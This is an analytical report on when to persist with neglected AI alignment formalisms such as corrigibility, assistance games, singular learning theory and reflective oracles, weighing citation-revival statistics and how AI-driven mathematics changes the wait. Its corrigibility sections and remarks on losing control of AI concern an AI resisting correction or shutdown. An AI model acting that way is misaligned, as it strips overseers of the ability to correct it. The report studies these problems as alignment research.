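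Soares and his co-authors recognized this and concluded that no known proposal met all their conditions. A critic who points out that the paper failed to solve the problem is therefore repeating its own conclusion. The paper contributed a statement of the problem that was clear enough for others to work on.

The off-switch game, Carey's reply to it and the 2025 impossibility theorem all address corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction and shutdown. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out designs with a single reward, which explains part of the difficulty. Yudkowsky's 2021 remark that the problem had resisted solution was reasonable for the version he had in mind, but it did not show that changing the design would be useless. The 2025 paper proposes a strict ranking of several rewards instead, though nobody has yet shown how to make a large neural network follow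 such a ranking reliably.

### Assistance games

Assistance games were formalized in 2016 but not demonstrated on a complex task until nine years later. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to a 2014 version by Fern and colleagues called "hidden-goal MDPs" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of choices made in sequence). A few researchers kept working on small versions, so assistance games were never fully neglected.

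One of the two things missing was an algorithm that could plan without knowing the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that improves an agent by trial and error. It failed because the assistant had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none.

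Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two problems. One part of a neural network predicts the finished building and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible moves. AssistanceZero is adapted from AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level.

| Assistant in the Minecraft task | Share of building completed | Simulated person's block actions | Share built by the assistant |
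|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

A realistic model of the person being helped had also been missing. Models that assumed near-perfect play built houses much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. The best assistants came from using a model that combined imitation of real players with search, a method published in 2022. Laidlaw and colleagues used recordings of only five people for the imitation. In a test with human participants, the resulting assistant got an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitating an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

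Both ingredients came from game-playing research and did not exist in 2016. The history of assistance games is therefore fairly similar to that of neural networks in the 1970s, on a smaller scale.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models, using it to decide when an assistant should ask a question. A language model lists possible readings of the request and weighs how well each fits the conversation. The program then simulates the user's answers and estimates how much each question would improve the result.

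Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that it has understood the request, a correct result is worth 10, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Acting at once has an expected value of 6. If asking a question settles the matter but reduces the value to the user by 1, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a mistake afterwards, and doing so reduces the value by 2, acting first is worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, which is better than asking.

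On a household planning test, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification. The method asked about a fifth as many questions as that model and needed no extra training. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, even when questions would have helped. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test more realistic by giving the assistant a different model of the user from the one that ran the simulation, but the users in these tests were still language models playing the part of people.

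Theorists have also found cases that are easier than the general problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which a person's first action can reveal the goal, if both players expect it to. The rest of the game can then be solved exactly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn nearly optimal strategies from repeated play. Its claim that the problem of computing and learning such strategies "has been unexplored" is too strong given AssistanceZero, though AssistanceZero has no comparable guarantees.

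The work of 2025 and 2026 has not answered the deepest objection to assistance games, which is that they may describe human values incorrectly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games assume a person has a utility function for the machine to discover. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If he was right, the function may not exist, and a machine that is uncertain about which function a person has would still be wrong to assume there is one. The problem doesn't arise in Minecraft because the experimenters supplied the blueprint.

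### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe began publishing singular learning theory around 1999. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Standard statistical theory measures the complexity of such models by counting their parameters, which can be badly misleading.

If a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output is always 0, the network is perfect whenever either weight is 0. Its error is proportional to a²b². A model whose error is a² + b² is perfect only when both weights are 0. When the weights range from −1 to 1, the settings that keep the error below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.0003 for the second model and about 0.22 for the network, roughly 700 times as much.

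Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this area shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. In an ordinary model λ is half the number of parameters, which gives 1 here. For the network it is only ½. The coefficient matters because a Bayesian learner with n examples favours the region of settings that has the smallest value of approximately

n · L + λ · log n,

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 569 and 697, so the simpler solution wins. With 100,000 they are about 50,115 and 49,345, and the complex one wins. The switch happens at roughly 20,000 examples. The theory thus predicts that a learner can suddenly change from one kind of solution to another.

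In statistics, a method Watanabe published in 2010 for comparing models came into wide use. But deep learning researchers lacked a practical way to estimate λ in a large network until 2023, when Edmund Lau and colleagues published a method that samples settings near the trained network and measures how much worse they perform. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a small language model with about three million parameters. Changes in the estimate divided the training into five stages, which matched changes in what the model could do. For example, it first learned common pairs of words and later learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text.

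The gap was therefore about 24 years. The result supports using the theory to observe training, but it is still a correlation in a small model. The theory also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, and it is not yet known how closely the two agree. Nobody has yet used the theory to make a leading AI system safe.

Singular learning theory is also an awkward example for defenders of agent foundations, because its late success is at least as good an argument for moving to research on neural networks as for staying with older theories of agents. The essay that recommends studying deep learning instead of agent foundations lists singular learning theory among the promising alternatives.

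### Computational mechanics

In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young published a way to measure the structure in a stream of data. Their method groups histories together if they lead to the same predictions about the future. These groups, which they called causal states, contain everything from the past that is useful for prediction. The idea grew into a theory called computational mechanics.

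A simple source shows what a predictor has to keep track of. It repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and then a coin flip that gives either. Someone who starts watching at a random moment gives each position in the cycle a probability of one third. If the first symbol is 0, it can't be the fixed 1, and it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the coin flip, because the coin gives 0 only half the time. If the second symbol is also 0, the first must have been the coin flip and the second the fixed 0, so the next symbol will be 1.

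A system that records only the odds for the next symbol can miss part of this knowledge. A new observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and so does someone who knows that the coin flip is next. Only the second person knows that a 0 will follow the flip, but the system would record the same odds for both.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict symbols from sources of this general kind. For a source with three hidden states, each set of probabilities for those states corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the theory predicted that the points would form a fractal pattern. A linear map from the network's internal activity reproduced the pattern. In a second source, different states of belief sometimes gave the same odds for the next symbol, and the network still represented them differently.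 This suggests that training a model to predict the next symbol can lead it to represent more about the future than it needs for that prediction.

For much of those 35 years, researchers had no networks like transformers, which date from 2017, on which to test the theory. But the theory had an active following among physicists all along, and its updating rule is ordinary Bayesian inference on a hidden Markov model, which other fields also knew well. Computational mechanics added a detailed prediction about the geometry. The experiments also used artificial sources whose true states the researchers knew. For natural language, the true states are unknown, so extending the method to a commercial language model is much harder.

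### Reflective oracles

An agent that reasons about another agent of the same kind faces a circular problem, because each has to predict a mind that is predicting it. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano published *Reflective Oracles*, which describes an idealized device for avoiding this circularity.

The oracle answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a probability p, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if that probability is below p. If that probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

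The last rule avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which is a contradiction. If q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is q = ½, where the rule allows the oracle to answer randomly.

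The 2015 paper proved that an oracle can satisfy these rules for all such programs at once. It also showed that agents using the oracle to choose their best actions end up in a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A year later Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to an older problem in game theory. A player who learns about an opponent by Bayesian updating must start by giving some probability to the opponent's true strategy, but an opponent who reasons equally well is usually too complex to be among the possibilities the player considers. With a reflective oracle, those possibilities can include agents as capable as the player.

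In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, many of them at Google, built on this line of work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent that is uncertain about itself can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which permits forms of cooperation that standard theory rules out. Also in 2025, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the 2016 result to a much wider range of games.

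The gap is ten years only if the 2016 paper doesn't count as uptake. It is also hard to name a missing ingredient that arrived in the meantime. AI agents increasingly deal with one another, which has made the question more interesting, but there is still no computer that can fully implement a reflective oracle. The later work shows that other theorists found the idea useful, but we don't yet know whether real agents behave as the theory describes.

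### Authors who gave up on their own work

Soares co-wrote both *Corrigibility* and *Logical Induction*, and by 2024 he no longer expected such research to produce useful results in time. Because he helped to invent these formalisms, defenders can less easily attribute his doubts to misunderstanding than they could an outside critic's.

Soares's change of mind deserves weight as a forecast, since few people knew better how quickly the research was moving. But he did not withdraw a theorem or identify a replacement, whereas Shortliffe dropped certainty factors for a method that answered the same question better, and others could check the comparison. Someone who expects advanced AI to take 40 years could agree with Soares about the mathematics and still continue the work.

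Yudkowsky's earliest reversal, by contrast, came from finding a fault in his plan's central premise. He helped found MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After he began to study the alignment problem, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI changed direction around 2003. The assumption was an informal belief rather than a formalism, but it is an example of a fault that more funding or another decade would not have fixed.

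### How far the resemblance goes

The four cases of late uptake differ in ways that matter for premise 3:

| Formalism | First work | Later work | Gap in years | What was missing | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | 2016 | 2025 | 9 | A planning algorithm and a realistic model of people | Alignment |
| Singular learning theory | 1999 | 2023 | 24 | A way to estimate λ in large networks | Statistics |
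| Computational mechanics | 1989 | 2024 | 35 | Trained networks to examine | Physics |
| Reflective oracles | 2015 | 2025 | 10 | Nothing that is easy to name | Alignment |

The two longest gaps are for theories that alignment researchers imported from other fields. Both fit the bibliometric pattern in which people in one field discover that old work from another is useful to them. But both theories already had readers and applications in their original fields. They are therefore evidence that alignment researchers can benefit from searching other fields, but only weak evidence about whether a neglected formalism that was invented for alignment and used nowhere else will recover.

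Of the two that began in alignment, only assistance games have led to a working system that people have tried. It was also clearest what they were missing. For logical induction and reflective oracles, supporters would need to name a development that could turn the theorems into methods. A much faster algorithm that keeps some of the guarantees would be a good example for logical induction. Unless supporters can name something like that, the resemblance to neural networks in 1971 is weak, because the critics and defenders of neural networks agreed then on what was missing.

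Premise 3 therefore holds for some formalisms but not for the group as a whole, and the cases that support it were chosen because somebody took them up. Nobody appears to have listed all the alignment formalisms proposed since 2000 and checked what became of each, so there is no base rate.

### Why citations are a poor guide here

Counting citations would not fill this gap, partly because the field is too young. MIRI turned to alignment around 2003 and to agent foundations in 2013. Applying the periods used in the physics data, a ten-year sleep and then a five-year test of awakening, takes 15 years. Logical induction, published in 2016, could not pass such a test before 2031, however useful it became before then.

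The field is also too small for an absence of late awakenings to be strong evidence against its formalisms. Of physics papers that had been quiet for ten years, about 1 in 3,100 later woke. If alignment researchers had produced 500 equally quiet formal papers, we would expect about 0.16 awakenings at that rate. The most likely outcome would be none, even if alignment formalisms were as promising as neglected physics papers.

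Much of the discussion also takes place in forum posts, which citation databases do not cover. Examples include the 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Altair's research agenda and the essay recommending the science of deep learning. When a reader of Bourgon's strategy update asked why MIRI did not use peer-reviewed journals, another replied that academic publishing is ten to a hundred times slower than placing an article in the media. A forum post can change what dozens of researchers work on without receiving any formal citations. The informality of these discussions also makes it hard to know which ideas were checked and found inadequate.

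Finally, names change, so a search for one name would miss part of the work on the same idea. Assistance games have also been called hidden-goal MDPs and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and some authors write "Garrabrant induction" for logical induction. Reading later papers to see what researchers used takes longer than counting mentions, but it is feasible in a field this small, and it can distinguish a paper that needed the formalism from one that mentioned it in passing.

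## How long to wait

Nobody has counted how many alignment formalisms recover from neglect. The best substitute is van Raan's equation, in which the number of papers that become often cited after s years of neglect is proportional to s^(−2.7). This gives a rough idea of how quickly the chance of revival falls. Whether the remaining chance justifies more work depends on the time and resources it would take, which is the subject of premise 4.

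### How quickly the chance fades

The calculation below is this report's own. Take only the papers that sleep for at least five years and do eventually wake. If the number waking after s years is proportional to s^(−2.7), the number waking later than year S is proportional to the area under that curve beyond S:

∫ s^(−2.7) ds, from S to infinity, = S^(−1.7) / 1.7.

Among papers that sleep past year 5, the share that sleep past year S is the area beyond year S divided by the area beyond year 5, which is (S/5)^(−1.7). This gives 2^(−1.7), or 31%, for ten years and 4^(−1.7), or 9%, for 20 years. Of the papers that wake after more than ten years, 1 − 1.5^(−1.7), or about half, wake by year 15.

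Most neglected papers never wake, however, and each quiet year makes it more likely that a given paper is one of them. If a formalism has a chance p of revival at year 5 and then stays quiet until year S, Bayes' rule gives its new chance as

p·r / (p·r + 1 − p), where r = (S/5)^(−1.7).

These two examples use invented starting chances. Formalism A has nothing special in its favour. Formalism B has a working demonstration, and its defenders can name the ingredient it lacks.

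| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism A | 2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Formalism B | 20% | 7% | 4% | 2% |

Even the 2% is high compared with the rate for medical papers, since only about 1 in 400 of those that received little attention for five years had gained recognition by year 20.

The table goes well beyond the evidence. Van Raan measured sleeps of five to ten years, so its figures for years 15 and 20 are extrapolations. He also counted citations of papers, but a formalism should count as revived only if it has become useful.

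The exponent is uncertain too. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019), a version of their medical study, puts it at about −1.7 for papers from the early 1980s and −3.0 for papers from 1998 to 2002. With the first exponent, 62% of late wakers sleep past ten years and 38% sleep past 20. With the second, the shares are 25% and 6%. Formalism B's chance at year 10 would be 13% with the first and 6% with the second. The counts also overlap, because a paper whose citations rise gradually can qualify as a five-, six- and seven-year sleeper. The year 10 figures are a usable rough guide, but the year 20 figures could be wrong by a factor of four.

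Years with few citations are also weaker evidence of failure than years with none. Van Raan found that the length of the sleep matters less for papers that get one or two citations a year than for those that get fewer. In the medical data, citations to the average sleeping beauty were already rising before they shot up. If a few new people have started to use a formalism, its estimated chance should therefore fall less each year than the table suggests.

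### What the remaining chance is worth

It makes sense to continue work on a formalism as long as

chance of revival in time × value of a revival > cost of continuing.

"In time" means before people build the systems that the formalism is for. The cost is what the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere. This rule somewhat favors old ideas, because it counts the whole chance of revival as a benefit of continuing the work. Continuing adds less if others would rediscover the idea anyway, as Polchinski did with Romans's.

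Suppose that reviving a formalism in time would be worth 100 years of one researcher's work on other safety problems, and that keeping it going for five years takes five researcher-years. Closing a good formalism is then a much worse mistake than keeping a bad one open, so premise 4 is true. Now suppose formalism B has been quiet for ten years and the systems are five years away. Its chance of revival in time is about half of 7.1%, or 3.6%. Closing it loses 3.6 researcher-years on average and saves five, so closing it is better even though premise 4 is true. The decision depends on how likely each mistake is as well as how bad it is, and premise 4 covers only how bad it is.

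How long to wait depends on the kind of commitment. The table below uses the same invented value of 100 researcher-years. Formalism A has a 0.3% chance of being revived in time.

| Commitment | Cost in researcher-years | Chance needed | Formalism A (0.3%) | Formalism B (3.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of a career | 5 | 5% | Stop | Stop |
| A one-year grant for one test | 1 | 1% | Stop | Continue |
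| A week a year keeping the work readable | 0.1 | 0.1% | Continue | Continue |

If a revival were worth 1,000 researcher-years instead, formalism B would also justify the career, and formalism A would justify the grant. People who agree about a formalism's chances may therefore disagree about whether to persist with it because they differ on how much a working theory of alignment would help.

A career is the hardest commitment to justify because a researcher has only one and cannot spread the risk. Committing a career to an idea can also go badly when the idea is right. In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that some experts and graduate students organized their whole research programmes around proving it, and that they proved many special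 cases. Then a startup using an internal Claude model proved the full conjecture in 2026. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years.

A funder can pay for one step at a time. A one-year grant for a test that the applicants describe in advance costs a fifth as much as the career in the table, and the result can change the estimate for the next grant. But the grant needs to contribute at least 1 percentage point of formalism B's 3.6% chance, or about 28% of it.

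Keeping work readable takes so little effort that it passes the test for almost any formalism with a non-negligible chance of later recognition. The mathematician David Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that his most innovative preprint never appeared in a journal. It stayed freely available, other papers cited it dozens of times, and its definitions went into a 700-page book on the subject. Teaching also preserves formal work. The computer scientist Aaron Roth's autumn 2026 graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers both the off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, ten years after they appeared.

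A record of an alignment formalism should count as readable only if it gives a newcomer the definitions, the known objections and the reason people stopped working on it. Such a record might have shortened the neglect of Polanyi's theory.

### The deadline objection

If researchers vindicate a formalism only after companies have built the systems it was meant for, it comes too late to make those systems safe. People who lose control of an AI system may get no chance to apply a better theory afterwards.

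Formalism B's 3.6% chance of revival already allows for a five-year deadline. That deadline only halves the chance, because revivals are more common in the earlier years. But recognition can come long before use. After backpropagation, neural networks took another 26 years to win over computer vision researchers. If turning a revived formalism into a tool takes three years, the revival has to come within two. Only 27% of those that revive after year 10 do so by year 12, which lowers formalism B's chance to 1.9%. If the tool takes five years or more, the chance is zero.

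Nobody knows the deadline, so an estimate should average over several possible ones. Someone who thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be 3, 10 or 30 years away, and still allows three years for development, gets a 3.5% chance for formalism B, all of it from the 10-year and 30-year cases. A theorist can therefore believe that advanced AI will probably arrive soon and still work for the case in which it doesn't. This is a reason to keep some slow research going, but not to ignore the deadline when choosing between slow and fast research.

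The deadline is the biggest problem for formalisms that depend on something not yet available. If that is ten years away and the AI systems are five years away, the formalism cannot be ready for those systems, however good it is. It could still help with later ones if people remain in control.

The value of success is also disputed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of an August 2026 debate, Yudkowsky expects current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligent systems. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, indicated that he strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, a useful theorem could arrive in time and still not be enough, which would make a revival less valuable even if it were just as likely.

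### Leaving the theory for AI to finish

One reply to the deadline objection is that humans can develop the theory partway and let AI researchers finish it.

The best evidence for this comes from Irving's organization, the AI safety startup Resolution. It used AI agents to formalize resolution of singularities, a theorem that lets mathematicians replace badly behaved shapes with simpler ones and that singular learning theory depends on (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). A researcher first wrote two plans with agents, a readable outline and a 112-page version broken into very small steps. A coordinating agent then assigned other agents to work out the mathematics, write it in Lean and check progress. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000 in computing costs. Resolution has already used the results to extend parts of singular learning theory.

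However, the detailed plan closely followed existing literature. Resolution's agents knew which theorem they had to prove, and mathematicians had already proved it. An unfinished alignment formalism may lack a theorem worth proving, or even settled definitions. Somebody then has to decide what to ask for, which was often the hard part of the original research.

There may also be little time to hand over the work, because AI systems able to complete a difficult theory of alignment might not exist until shortly before the systems that need it, or might be the same systems. Trusting the work is also a problem, because a proof checker can catch a false proof from an unreliable AI but not a definition of safety that leaves out something important.

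This reply also weakens the case for spending a career on proofs now. If machines will soon prove theorems easily, people contribute most by stating the problem precisely, listing the assumptions and recording what has failed. These records also keep a dormant formalism readable.

### When the clock starts

All the figures so far are counted from publication. Defenders of a neglected idea could reasonably object that it had no chance to succeed until its missing ingredient was available, so the years before that are not evidence against it.

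*Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Works in Progress, 2023) gives the example of a jellyfish protein that glows green, which Osamu Shimomura and colleagues reported in 1962. Over the next 19 summers, researchers caught 85,000 jellyfish to get enough of the protein to study, but Shimomura later said he had known of no use for it. Biologists cloned its gene in 1992, and two years later Martin Chalfie and colleagues published a way to use the protein as a marker in living cells. The wait was 32 years from the 1962 report but two years from the cloning of the gene.

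The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen needed advances in both theory and equipment. It questioned whether quantum mechanics describes reality completely, but physicists had no way to test the alternative. John Bell supplied a testable prediction in 1964, and in 1969 John Clauser and colleagues put it in a form better suited to real experiments. Equipment in the 1970s was still too poor for conclusive experiments, but advances in lasers made them possible in the early 1980s. Citations of the 1935 paper rose later that decade.

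In the alignment cases, the wait after the last missing ingredient was similarly short. Assistance games took three years from a realistic way to model people (2022) to the Minecraft assistant. Singular learning theory took one year from a practical estimate of λ (2023) to the experiments on a small language model. Computational mechanics took seven years from transformers (2017) to the experiments on belief states. These cases are all successes, so they do not show how often a formalism gets its last ingredient and still fails. But they suggest that a useful formalism should produce something within about seven years of getting it.

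There are good arguments against starting the clock this late. If the ingredient never arrives, the clock never starts, and no failure can count against the idea. Defenders can also choose the ingredient after the fact. Biologists had been cloning genes since the 1970s, so a critic could say that the method was available for about 20 years before anyone tried it on the jellyfish protein. Each time an ingredient arrives and results don't follow, defenders can name another, as supporters of Cyc did.

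The best solution is to set separate time limits for judging whether the idea is sound and for deciding whether to keep funding it. The first can start when the missing ingredient becomes available, if defenders named it beforehand. The second has to start now, because the deadline for AI safety will not be extended because a formalism still lacks an algorithm.

### Counting attempts instead of years

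Time is only a proxy for how much effort people have put into using a formalism. We could learn much more about whether it works from five serious failures in one year than from twenty years in which nobody tried to use it.

Suppose a sound formalism has a 30% chance of giving a useful result each time a competent group tries, and an unsound one has no chance. If a formalism starts with a 20% chance of being sound, five failed attempts reduce that to 4%, but twenty years in which nobody tries leave it at 20%. If even a sound formalism would succeed only 5% of the time, five failures reduce the chance only to 16%. Early searches for genetic exchange in bacteria were roughly like this last case, since each was unlikely to detect the exchange even though it occurs.

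Counting attempts is harder than counting years. Failed attempts often go unpublished, and people disagree about which ones were serious. Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. In the 1960s, for example, a third group using threshold units would probably have failed to train a second layer, as Widrow's and Nilsson's did. A lack of attempts is sometimes also evidence against a formalism, because able researchers avoid problems they expect to be hopeless.

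Attempts take much less effort with AI, which is a reason to rely more on this measure. But AI also makes shared failures a bigger problem, since a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same idea. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, and inferred that the company had tried it. The startup's proof became public about a month later.

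### Grounds for an immediate verdict

Some evidence justifies calling a formalism dead without any waiting period. There are four main grounds, and each has a weaker version that people can easily mistake for it:

| Ground | What critics must establish | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A refuting theorem | The central claim is false or its conditions contradict each other | A theorem about one special case |
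| A false core assumption | Real systems violate it, no repair is likely, and the results depend on it | An assumption that is only approximately true |
| A better replacement | Another method answers the same question at least as well | A more popular method for a different question |
| No result after the ingredient arrived | Competent groups tried and failed for long enough | Nobody has tried yet |

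Once a theorem refutes a hypothesis, waiting longer cannot save it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the model found a faster algorithm.

People often read more into a theorem than it proves. After the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, for yes-or-no questions about random data, and that most specialists had not expected this kind to exist. The proof doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors numbers. Domingos later posted a partial correction. Readers should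 likewise be careful not to read too much into the impossibility theorem about corrigibility.

A false assumption is fatal only if the conclusion depends on it. Laidlaw and colleagues could drop the assumption of near-perfect play without giving up assistance games, but Yudkowsky's early plan depended on the premise that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

A correct formalism can become unnecessary when something replaces it. For example, computer scientists built many results on the Unique Games Conjecture before anyone knew whether it was true. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with direct proofs of its main applications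 that do not use it. Anyone who cared only about those applications no longer needs the conjecture.

The last ground requires a time limit, and defenders and critics should agree on it before the ingredient arrives. Given the alignment cases above, seven years is defensible, provided that several independent groups try. A shorter limit makes sense for questions that AI can work on directly.

### How AI changes the wait

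Mathematical questions have recently become much easier to settle. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reports that in spring 2026 a Google DeepMind system settled nine more problems posed by Paul Erdős and wrote its proofs in Lean. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 372 results. By then, *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reported that language models produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

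Experts' predictions about these questions were also mixed. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which is true. Most specialists also expected the opposite answer to a question about building quantum operations with the help of a classical device. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) grows roughly as n^ω, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω is 2. An AI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. But specialists were right about the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and about whether randomness helps computers with very little memory. Experts' confidence about an unproved statement is therefore a weak reason to declare a formalism dead, particularly when an AI might soon settle the question.

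AI can also shorten the neglect of work that few people know about. In 2025, AI literature searches found published solutions to several Erdős problems that a website devoted to them still listed as open. A 2023 article in Works in Progress had expressed hope for something similar, at a time when programs that searched the literature for new hypotheses still produced many useless combinations. But better searching does little for formalisms that critics have already read.

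There is also much more to search. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, a record and almost twice the 20,569 of September 2024. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to 闻乐 (2026). In response, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October. If people still spent the same total time reading papers in the artificial intelligence category, each new paper would get, on average, less than a sixth of the attention a new paper got in 2024.

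Daniel Litt's *The End of Mathematics* (2026) describes a future to avoid, not a prediction, in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls amid an explosion of output. Some of the delay has already moved from finding proofs to understanding them. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, apparently nobody understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with other experts for weeks before lecturing on it in November. Her three-hour talk did not get to one of the main parts of the argument. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends curated collections of mathematics and reusable formal libraries, which would help both dormant and new work.

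Even unlimited research speed could only double formalism B's 3.6% chance of a revival in time, because most of the doubt is about whether it will ever be useful. Suppose AI makes theoretical work ten times as fast but also cuts the time left from five years to two and a half. That leaves time for 25 years' worth of research at the current pace. By the earlier formula, 88% of eventual revivals would then come in time, up from 50%, and formalism B's chance would rise to about 6.3%.

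Proofs cannot remove all of that doubt. An AI might find a much faster version of logical induction, or prove that some set of conditions for corrigibility is consistent, but it could not prove that a trained network has the kind of goals a definition assumes, because that is an empirical fact about the network. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) describes Tao's view that mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, and that solving problems was always a proxy for insight and new concepts. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) similarly argues that people should take an active part in deciding what happens to mathematics. For alignment, that includes choosing definitions and checking them against real systems. A formalism whose main weakness is a doubtful assumption about neural networks still has to wait for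 experiments, however quickly machines can prove its theorems.
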